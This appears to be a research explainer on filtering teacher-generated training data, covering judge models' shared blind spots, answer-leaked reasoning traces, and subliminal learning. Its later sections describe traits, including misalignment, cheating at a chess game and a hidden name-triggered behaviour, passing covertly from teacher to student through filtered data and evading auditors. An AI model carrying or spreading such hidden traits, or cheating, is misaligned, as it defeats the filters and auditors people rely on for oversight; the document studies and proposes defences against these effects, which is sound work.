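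The main data came from school pupils. One pupil-style solution to (−8) − (−5) takes 5 from 8 to get 3, then makes the result negative because the question contains negatives. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. A training pair containing this solution to the first problem would pass a check of the final answer.

When a fault is rare, a filter can remove several good training pairs for each bad one. On the pupils' answers, Gemini and two Llama models each caught 82% to 84% of the flawed explanations behind correct answers. Gemini wrongly flagged 6% of sound explanations, while the Llama models flagged 32% and 45%. Only about 1.6% of all the answers were correct with flawed reasoning, so even Gemini flagged about four sound explanations for every flawed one it caught.

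### Calculating the residual error rate

Let $e$ be the error rate before filtering, $f$ the share of wrong pairs that the filter keeps, and $t$ the share of correct pairs that it keeps. Wrong pairs that survive make up $ef$ of the original dataset, and correct pairs that survive make up $(1-e)t$. The residual error rate is

$$\frac{ef}{ef + (1-e)t}.$$

As an illustration, take the Self-Instruct output error rate, $e = 0.42$, and the judge that removed about 71% of ill-formed pairs, so $f = 0.29$. Assume that the filter keeps 90% of correct pairs, so $t = 0.90$. Then

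$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.29}{0.42 \times 0.29 + 0.58 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.122}{0.644} \approx 19\%.$$

About 53,000 of the 82,439 Self-Instruct pairs would remain, and about 10,000 of those would be wrong.

This is an example, not an estimate for any real dataset. The value of 0.29 comes from 24 pairs in test data rather than training data. Many were badly posed questions, which a judge may find easier or harder to spot than false answers. The 95% Wilson interval for the share removed runs from 51% to 85%, which would put the residual error rate between 11% and 28%. Changing $t$ matters much less, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 raises the result only from 19% to 20%.

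The effect of several filters is easier to see in the ratio of wrong pairs to correct ones. A filter multiplies this ratio by $f/t$:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}} \text{ after filtering} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{f}{t}.$$

In the example, the ratio falls from 0.72 to 0.23. A filter that discards pairs at random has $f = t$, so it shrinks the dataset without lowering its error rate. A second filter with the same $f$ and $t$, whose mistakes are independent of the first filter's, lowers the ratio to 0.075 and the residual error rate to 7%. If the second filter makes exactly the same decisions as the first, the residual error rate stays at 19%.

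Most real combinations will fall between these cases. An auditor can check a random sample of the pairs that passed the first filter, mark which are wrong, then run the second filter on the sample and count how many of the wrong pairs it keeps. If it keeps 60% of the wrong pairs and 90% of the correct ones, the residual error rate in the example falls from 19% to 13%. Testing the second filter on unfiltered data would overstate its benefit, because many of the errors it caught would be ones the first filter already removes.

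### Why filters and teachers share blind spots

Language models are often trained on much of the same web text, so a misconception common in that text can end up in both the teacher and the judge. The two may come from the same company, or even be the same model. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 both wrote the training examples and judged them. The judge received fresh instructions and did not see the step-by-step plan the teacher had followed, but neither precaution removes a misconception the model learned in training.

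Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how far two models share their mistakes. Simply counting agreements does not work, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone. The measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy:

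$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the average probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions,

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the two models' probabilities for that option. If every question has $k$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

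$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers both models being right. The second covers both choosing the same wrong option, on the assumption that unrelated models spread their errors evenly.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their choice. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If half of each model's errors are the same wrong answers to the same questions, and the rest fall on different questions, the models agree 80% of the time. CAPA is then (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means the models always agree. CAPA counts two models that choose different wrong options as disagreeing.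 This makes it suitable for filters, where the danger is a judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the teacher.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They gave 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the answers to the version with options to measure similarity. Nine judges then marked the other answers right or wrong without seeing reference answers. Each judge's marks rose with similarity, with an average linear correlation of 0.84. Part of this was due to accuracy, since better models also resembled the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

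For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Without options to choose from, the smaller Qwen model probably did no better than 41%, so about 30 of every 100 answers it gave were probably wrong but passed. The correlations alone don't show how many wrong answers pass, because a judge can also raise a model's score by rejecting fewer of its correct answers.

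Earlier studies found that judges favour their own output, and some public rankings responded by excluding the judge from the models being ranked. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favoured any model whose answers were similar to their own. Their results suggest that excluding the judge is not enough, and that choosing a judge from another company is not enough either. They also found that the mistakes of leading models became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued, a more capable judge will catch more errors overall, but a larger share of the errors it misses will be ones the teacher also makes. The judges in this experiment had at most 72 billion parameters and were much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

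Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right. *From Procedures to Permissions* compared GLM-5.2's verdicts with GPT-6 Sol's on 100 random examples, and the two agreed on 91%. GLM-5.2 passed about 65% of the full set. If GPT-6 Sol passed a similar share, unrelated verdicts would agree about 55% of the time, so 91% is far above chance. This agreement shows that the filter would have made similar decisions with another judge. To check whether those decisions were correct, people would need to mark a sample themselves.

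### Does removing wrong answers improve the student?

The largest set of comparisons suggests that it often doesn't. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1 for each experiment, applied a filter, and trained a seven-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. They also trained one student on a random half and another on all 63,200. These are the average scores on three mathematics tests, with standard errors of about one point:

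| Answers used for training | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| All, unfiltered (twice as many) | 65.6 |
| Random half | 64.8 |
| Without long paragraphs | 64.5 |
| Shortest answers | 63.7 |
| English only | 63.1 |
| Passed by a GPT model as checker | 61.4 |

The filter meant to select correct answers produced the weakest student in mathematics, which scored 3.4 points below one trained on a random selection of the same size. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not just chance. In code, the best filter was a small classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from those of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. In science, it was a rule that kept the longest answers. Neither checked whether an answer was right, and neither improved on keeping everything by enough to justify the lost data. Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline.

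Their experiments on selecting questions suggest one reason. Selecting the questions that a model rated hardest worked best for code, and selecting those that drew the longest answers worked best for mathematics and science. The best selection beat a random one by an average of 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code. A checker that rejects more answers to hard questions, whether they are wrong or merely difficult to follow, counteracts this selection.

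These scores measure how well a student solves problems in general and cannot show whether it learned a particular false belief from the wrong answers, since such a belief might affect only a few questions and barely change the average. DeepSeek-R1 was also a strong teacher, so its data may have contained fewer errors to remove than a dataset like Self-Instruct.

Shen and colleagues found a similar result for changes to code. They gave the teacher a randomly chosen function and a vague complaint about it, and it edited the codebase. The teacher then wrote a description of its edit and tried to reproduce it from the description alone. Instead of running tests, the researchers measured how many of the changed lines in the first edit, $P_1$, also appeared in the second, $P_2$:

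$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

With training sets of up to 7,400 examples, students trained on second attempts with no required overlap did about as well as students trained on complete matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong attempt can teach useful skills, such as finding the relevant part of a codebase and turning an intention into an edit.

The conclusion is stronger than the statistics support. The test for differences between thresholds gave $p = 0.066$, just short of the usual standard for significance, and the researchers say that their three runs per condition cannot reliably detect gaps below 2 to 3 percentage points. Strict matching could therefore help by a point or two. A complete match also means only that the same teacher made the same edit twice, and both edits can be wrong. The experiment therefore compared strict and loose agreement, and is weaker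 evidence of what correct tests would add.

Another comparison used Claude 3.7 as the teacher and 4,776 examples in each set. A student trained on fully matched SERA data, which has no test verification, solved 30.0% of the evaluation tasks. A student trained on data from SWE-smith, an earlier pipeline that verifies fixes with tests, solved 25.3%. The two pipelines also create their tasks differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, but it shows that a student can do as well without test-verified data.

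*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared training data from two teachers, keeping only solutions whose final answer matched a reference. Both teachers had the same computing budget, so the smaller, Gemma2-9B, could write three times as many solutions as Gemma2-27B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller teacher solved up to 11% more problems and produced many more distinct correct solutions. In a hand check of 50 solutions from each teacher, it also reached the right answer through wrong reasoning more often, by 7%. A seven-billion-parameter student still did about 6% better, in relative terms, when trained on the smaller teacher's data. More problems and more varied solutions apparently outweighed the extra bad reasoning. Because the filter removed solutions with wrong final answers, the experiment gives no evidence that wrong answers are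 harmless.

Two datasets that pass the same filter can also differ in quality. Tian and colleagues' three teachers answered the same instructions and met the same threshold, but students trained on each teacher's answers scored 84.3, 79.4 and 70.9 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The answers differed in length, predictability and other ways that the threshold did not measure.

### The case for strict filtering

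Strict filtering made a large difference in *From Procedures to Permissions*. The student had to divide a job among several helper models and decide which tools and files each could use. A judge rejected 1,542 of the 4,413 training examples for faults such as incomplete work and access to protected files. The student trained on the remaining 2,871 scored 44.6 on a combined measure of completed work and good management. A student trained on randomly selected examples scored 32.8, little better than the base model's 30.8.

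Within that score, training on the unfiltered examples reduced precision but not task completion. The share of tasks completed rose from 45.0% in the base model to 49.2%, and filtered data raised it to 56.6%. Precision in granting access to tools fell from 59.9% to 57.7% with unfiltered data, and precision in granting access to files fell from 35.4% to 30.5%. With filtered data, they rose to 73.3% and 59.5%. The judge was the same model as the teacher, so a filter can be well worth using even when it shares the teacher's blind spots.

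One explanation fits both this result and the OpenThoughts comparisons. Most steps in a long mathematical solution may be useful even if the final answer is wrong. But an example meant to teach which files to share teaches little of use about that if it shares the wrong ones. The same is probably true of examples that teach facts, labels or safety advice. A developer therefore has more reason to filter strictly when the student is meant to learn what the answers contain than when it is mainly meant to learn a way of working.

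Yu and colleagues also found a clear benefit from filtering. Students trained on their 5,000 unfiltered problems averaged 53.0 across four mathematics and science tests, while those trained on the 2,926 problems that passed the filter averaged 57.2. Even a filtered set of 893 problems gave 54.2. However, they used reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own solutions and training rewards those that match the recorded answer. If that answer is wrong, training penalises every correct solution, so the gain from filtering may differ in supervised fine-tuning.

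The main drawback of a strict filter is that it removes many hard problems. Suppose a dataset is half easy problems, of which the teacher gets 95% right, and half hard problems, of which it gets 30% right. If the teacher answers each problem once and the filter keeps only answers that match a reference, hard problems would fall from 50% of the dataset to 24%. An agreement filter would often reduce that share further, because a correct answer that the teacher reaches only 30% of the time may not be its most common answer. The student would then train mostly on problems the teacher already found easy.

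Taking more samples recovers some hard problems, as it did with the smaller Gemma teacher, but it also lets in more solutions that reach the right answer by luck despite bad reasoning. Alternatively, a developer can send the problems on which the answers disagree to a stronger model or a person. This costs more per problem, but unlike a vote, it can separate hard problems from broken ones.

### Choosing filters that fail on different errors

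Two filters work best together when they miss different errors. A reference answer from a textbook can catch a mistake that the teacher and the judge share, and a judge can flag bad reasoning that the reference check doesn't examine. Adding a second vote by the teacher to a judge from the same model family will probably help much less. The table applies to tasks that have correct references and tests, which open-ended advice often lacks.

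| Error | Format rules | Reference answer | Code tests | Agreement | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or cut-off answer | Catch most | Catches most | Catch most | Catches many | Catches most |
| Instruction that cannot be carried out | Catch a few, by telltale words | Usually none exists | Catch some, when no solution passes | Catches many, along with hard problems | Catches many |
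| Random error in the final answer | Miss | Catches | Catch if a test covers it | Catches most | Catches many |
| Systematic error in the final answer | Miss | Catches | Catch if a test covers it | Misses | Catches some, fewer if it resembles the teacher |
| Wrong reasoning, right answer | Miss | Misses | Miss | Misses | Catches some |
| True of the teacher, false of the student | Catch known phrases, such as a model's name | Misses | Miss | Misses | Catches some, if its instructions mention them |

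## Faults the student learns from pairs that pass every check

A pair can have a clear instruction, a correct answer and reasoning with no obvious mistake, and still make the student worse. This can happen when the teacher had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, or when the teacher has a trait, such as a preference for owls or a tendency to cheat, that the student can pick up from text about unrelated subjects.

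### Reasoning written towards a known answer

When a teacher keeps failing a problem, a developer can show it the reference answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The problem then stays in the training data, and the pair passes a correctness filter because the teacher only had to copy the final answer from its prompt. STaR, an influential method from 2022, handles failed problems this way.

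Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much this harms the student. They had Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, write traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts. The "blind" prompt gave only the problem. The "leaked" prompt also gave the reference answer, and the model had to write a trace that arrived at it. The researchers drew two traces per problem from each prompt, kept the first one with a correct final answer, and used the 935 problems that had a correct trace from both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind traces and another on the leaked ones, with the same settings.

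Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 95.1 after training on blind traces and 78.9 after training on leaked traces. The table gives averages over three training runs. For the two programming tests, the researchers trained separate students on 379 programming problems, and the leaked prompt contained a reference solution.

| Test | Blind traces | Leaked traces |
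|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva, university science and mathematics | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025, harder competition mathematics | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+, programming | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| HumanEval+, programming | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 37.6 | 40.2 |

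The drop in score generally grew with difficulty. The two students did equally well on the easiest level of MATH-500, but the one trained on leaked traces scored about 20 points lower on the two hardest levels. On the 60 AIME problems, the average number solved fell from 43 to about 27.

Leaked traces were usually shorter than blind ones, by about 5,800 characters on average, so the student might have learned to reason too briefly. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of the leaked trace for the same problem, keeping the correct answer at the end. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0 on MATH-500, so length does not explain the loss.

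The leaked traces did no measurable harm on the multiple-choice tests. Lee and colleagues say this is because choosing an option takes little derivation. That explanation fits MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, better than GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions often take several steps to solve. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

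### What an early answer teaches

A teacher that already knows the answer tends to mention it early and then argue for it. Lee and colleagues measured this with the answer-first rate. If $\text{pos}(c)$ is the point in trace $c$ where the reference answer first appears, as a share of the trace's length, then the rate for a set of traces $C$ is

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{\text{number of traces in } C \text{ with } \text{pos}(c) < 0.2}{|C|}.$$

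The rate was 26.6% for the blind traces and 47.4% for the leaked ones. The answer appeared in the first twentieth of the reasoning in 42% of leaked traces, compared with 13% of blind traces.

The instruction to reason towards the answer caused most of the damage. In further experiments, Lee and colleagues still showed the teacher the answer but changed its instructions. When they told it to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the answer-first rate fell to 36.0% and the loss on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two neutral instructions, "final-check" and "out-of-band", reduced the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points. The true losses for these two may be about a point larger, because the researchers trained those students with a memory-saving method, and a blind student trained the same way scored 96.2 in one run.

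Lee and colleagues also split the 935 leaked traces by when they stated the answer and trained a student on each part. Some problems might invite early answers and also make poor training material, so the researchers trained two control students on the blind traces for the same problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one training run:

| Leaked traces | Score | Blind traces, same problems | Loss |
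|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first fifth (438) | 64.2 | 94.0 | 29.8 |
| Answer later or never (497) | 86.2 | 94.8 | 8.6 |

The two losses differ by 21.2 points, but the paper lists the difference as 16.9, which is an average over three runs. The student trained on late-answer traces beat the one trained on early-answer traces by 22.0, 13.2 and 18.0 points. The control students differed by 0.8 points in the first run, and subtracting 0.8 from each gap gives 21.2, 12.4 and 17.2, which average 16.9. The paper gives no control scores for the other two runs, so the researchers may have trained the controls only once. Early-answer traces did more harm in every run, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

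A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the early answer itself lowers the student's score. Lee and colleagues took the 438 early-answer traces and deleted only the line where the answer first appears in each, typically 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8 instead of 64.2.

Such a small amount of text can matter because training acts most strongly on tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and early in a leaked trace the student has no way to work out the answer. The student probably learns to commit to an answer before working it out. After training on leaked traces, it stated its answers earlier on new problems, without seeing the solutions. It also wrote longer traces than the blind student and failed to reach a usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student.

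### Other models and smaller doses

The damage is easy to miss when the student still improves. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another reasoning model, scored 79.6 on MATH-500 before training, 82.4 after training on its own leaked traces and 89.7 after training on its own blind ones. A developer who trained it only on the leaked traces would have seen a gain of about three points, without knowing that the blind traces would have added about seven more.

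Changing the teacher does not remove the problem. A Qwen3-8B student lost 14.8 points when trained on leaked traces from Nemotron and 10.2 points when trained on those from GLM, both models from other families. A smaller Qwen student trained on Qwen3-8B's leaked traces lost an average of 6.9 points over three runs, although the results ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2.

Most pipelines would show the teacher the answer only for problems it had failed. Lee and colleagues imitated this by adding leaked traces for failed problems to a set of blind traces, making 46% of the total leaked. The student scored 91.2, compared with 95.2 for a student trained on the blind traces alone. This four-point drop is much smaller than 16 points, but the added problems were meant to improve the student.

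The loss varied widely among the eight models that Lee and colleagues trained on their own traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did not state the answer any earlier when it could see the answer, and it lost only 1.2 points. Qwen3-1.7B's answer-first rate rose by 26 points, and it lost 29.8. Across the eight models, the rise in this rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss. The researchers used this relationship to predict a loss of 17.4 points for a Nemotron model before training it, and it lost 17.6. However, eight models is a small sample, and the researchers left out a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, because training on either kind of trace left it unable to finish its answers.

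### Looking for leaked traces in a dataset

An auditor who has only the pairs can calculate the answer-first rate, because each pair contains both the trace and the answer. Deciding what rate is suspicious is harder. Nemotron's leaked traces had a rate of 40.0%, but Qwen3-8B reached 38.7% on MATH-500 without being shown the answers. The two rates come from different problems, and some problems tend to produce early answers even in blind traces. Among the 438 problems whose leaked traces stated the answer early, 49% of the blind traces did so too, compared with 6% for the other problems.

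A single early answer is therefore weak evidence. An auditor who can use the teacher can get better evidence by having it solve a sample of the same problems without the answers, then comparing how often early answers appear in each set of traces. Without the teacher, comparing parts of the dataset may still help. If early answers are much more common in one source of problems than in another of similar difficulty, that is a reason to ask how the developers obtained the traces.

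Removing the traces that state the answer early fixes only part of the problem, since the student trained on the remaining leaked traces still scored 8.6 points below its control. The reliable fix is to regenerate the traces without showing the teacher the answer. Developers can save later auditors much of this work by storing the teacher's full prompt with each pair.

These results apply most clearly to problems that need a derivation. The harm may be smaller or different for safety questions like those in the LLM-jp-4 data, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

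### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. In the simplest case, they gave a teacher model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named owls much more often than it had before training.

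*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite. This control rules out training on numbers alone as the cause of the preference.

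The effect also occurred with code and reasoning traces, and with a more worrying trait, misalignment, which here means giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

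To check whether their filters had missed a clue, the researchers asked language models to classify the data, showed models examples of it in a prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The strongest evidence against an overlooked clue came from using a different student model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. A hint about owls that a reader could understand should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

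Measuring propagation requires a different control here because there is no faulty pair to correct. The right comparison is with a student trained on pairs the same model wrote without the trait, as in the 12% control.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

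For a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that a small training step has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$, giving it the trait. The student is still at $\theta_0$ and now takes one step to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the output on that input changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's derivatives at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and the student's step is

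$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two steps is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's step came from training on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl", the student's step will make that sentence more likely, or at worst leave its probability unchanged, even if the student trained only on numbers. A student that starts from other parameters has a different $J$, and its output differs from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, so its step can point in any direction relative to $\Delta_T$.

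The theorem allows the overlap to be zero, so it doesn't imply that a student will start to name owls. In a discussion of their summary, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone. The theorem covers one training step each for the teacher and the student, but real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities on unfiltered outputs, while the students in the main experiments learned from sampled and filtered text.

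*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete account of how a teacher's preference can reach a student through lists of numbers. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of values called activations. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the activations in a fairly constant direction, and adding that shift directly to the activations of a model without the prompt makes it talk about cats too. The shift also slightly changes which numbers the model picks when it continues a list. A student can imitate those choices by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats.

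To test this, Blank and colleagues left the system prompt in place but removed the shift from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its trait-related behaviour. The account also explains why transfer depends on a shared starting point, since a model with a different starting point responds to the same numbers with different internal directions.

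### Which traits transfer, and under what training

Blank and colleagues found that a trait was more likely to transfer if adding its shift by hand could produce it. Of 16 animal preferences, four could not be produced this way in Qwen2.5-7B, including those for rabbits and frogs, and none of the four transferred. Which preferences transfer also depends on the training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs to the same model by tuning the size of the training steps.

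More complex traits can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment whose data most resembles an ordinary instruction dataset. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions and removed any pair with words related to counting or spelling. After training on the remaining pairs, a student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

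Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such questions and never to questions with a man's name or no name. In another experiment, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that didn't cheat tried to cheat no more often than the original model.

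In the main French experiment and in the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Students trained only on text learned less. In the French experiment, such a student needed 50 times as much data, and its rate of French replies peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. When the teacher's skill was predicting the outputs of a random mathematical function, a student trained on text learned the answer format but none of the function. A developer who gets only text from a teacher is therefore less exposed to complex traits, but not fully protected from them.

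Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about whether the effect would occur in ordinary training. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many are added. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. They concluded that LoRA caused the effect.

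Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same step size for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When the step size was tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all parameters trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all parameters also produced a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new sequences.

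The highest figures overstate what a typical developer would see, because Feng and colleagues report results for the step size that produced the strongest preference. Developers usually choose the step size that gives the model its best predictions on examples held back from training. When the researchers chose it that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly did at any rank.

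Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only when the system prompt was the same in training and testing, so a test with a different prompt could miss it completely. One student, trained under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

### Transfer between model families

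Later experiments found that a trait can pass between models with different starting points, contrary to the original claim, though the effect is usually much smaller. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose training history they knew in detail, so they could change one shared feature at a time. They measured how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and by how much when it did.

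| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every condition produced more runs with a clear effect than chance would, but the medians exclude all other runs, so typical transfer between different models was even smaller. Larger models gave a similar result. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting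 from Qwen to a Nemotron model.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. In phantom transfer, a variant Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, a teacher with a preference for something like Catholicism or the United Kingdom answers ordinary Alpaca instructions. A word filter and a judge model remove answers that hint at the preference, yet students from other families still acquire it.

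At least part of this is a filtering failure. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found them in about one in 200 of the released pairs. When they judged a sample again with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model than the original judge, it rejected about half of the pairs containing a listed word and 2% of the others. They then had the teacher write a new dataset and filtered it with Gemini. Students trained on this data named Catholicism about half as often at the lowest rank, though the researchers trained only one student per setting. Stronger judges can therefore reduce transfer through prose, but they have not been able to reduce it through number sequences.

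### What weakens the transfer

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested ways to stop a teacher's trait from passing to the student while keeping the useful part of the training. Their teacher models had a preference for a particular animal and wrote reasoning for school mathematics problems. The researchers removed any reasoning that reached a wrong answer or mentioned the animal. The method that worked best adds a penalty to the loss whenever the student's token probabilities move away from the base model's. The penalty is strong during the first pass through the data and then fades to zero.

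Across five models, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and training with the penalty raised it by 0.9. Mathematics scores rose by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it, although the Llama model's gain was about seven points smaller with the penalty. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently. Applying the penalty late in training helped less than applying it early, probably because the student had already begun to acquire the trait.

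This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues, who found that penalties made transfer stronger. Most of their penalties limited how far the student's parameters could move, and they tuned the strength to maximize transfer. One student went from almost never naming cats to doing so about 80% of the time. A likely explanation is that a limit on parameters pushes the student to fit the data with one simple change, such as a general liking for cats. A penalty on probabilities discourages it from copying the slight differences between the teacher's choices and the base model's. Nobody has compared the two methods in the same experiment, so a developer would need to test a penalty to know whether it helps.

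Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, reduced a student's rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% by limiting how far training could move the student along the direction of the trait. To use this method, the developer has to know which trait to look for, and often doesn't.

### What an auditor can learn about hidden traits

An auditor who sees only the pairs has little chance of finding a trait that passes between copies of the same model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested AI agents that could inspect the training data and question the fine-tuned model, among other tools. This kind of transfer, called subliminal learning, was still the hardest of the tested attacks for them to detect.

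Counting how often each number appears in a dataset may reveal a problem that reading the data doesn't. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then filled new sequences with numbers drawn at random in those proportions. In small Pythia models, these artificial sequences passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, so simple frequencies carried much of the signal. In OLMo models, the share was only 5% to 36%. An auditor could compare a dataset's frequencies with those in data from the same model without the trait. A difference would show that something had changed the teacher, but it wouldn't identify the trait.

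*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) searches for biases in prose that affects several model families, using only the text and no model activations. The words that reveal a bias appear to depend on which model wrote the dataset, so a word list made for one teacher may not work for another.

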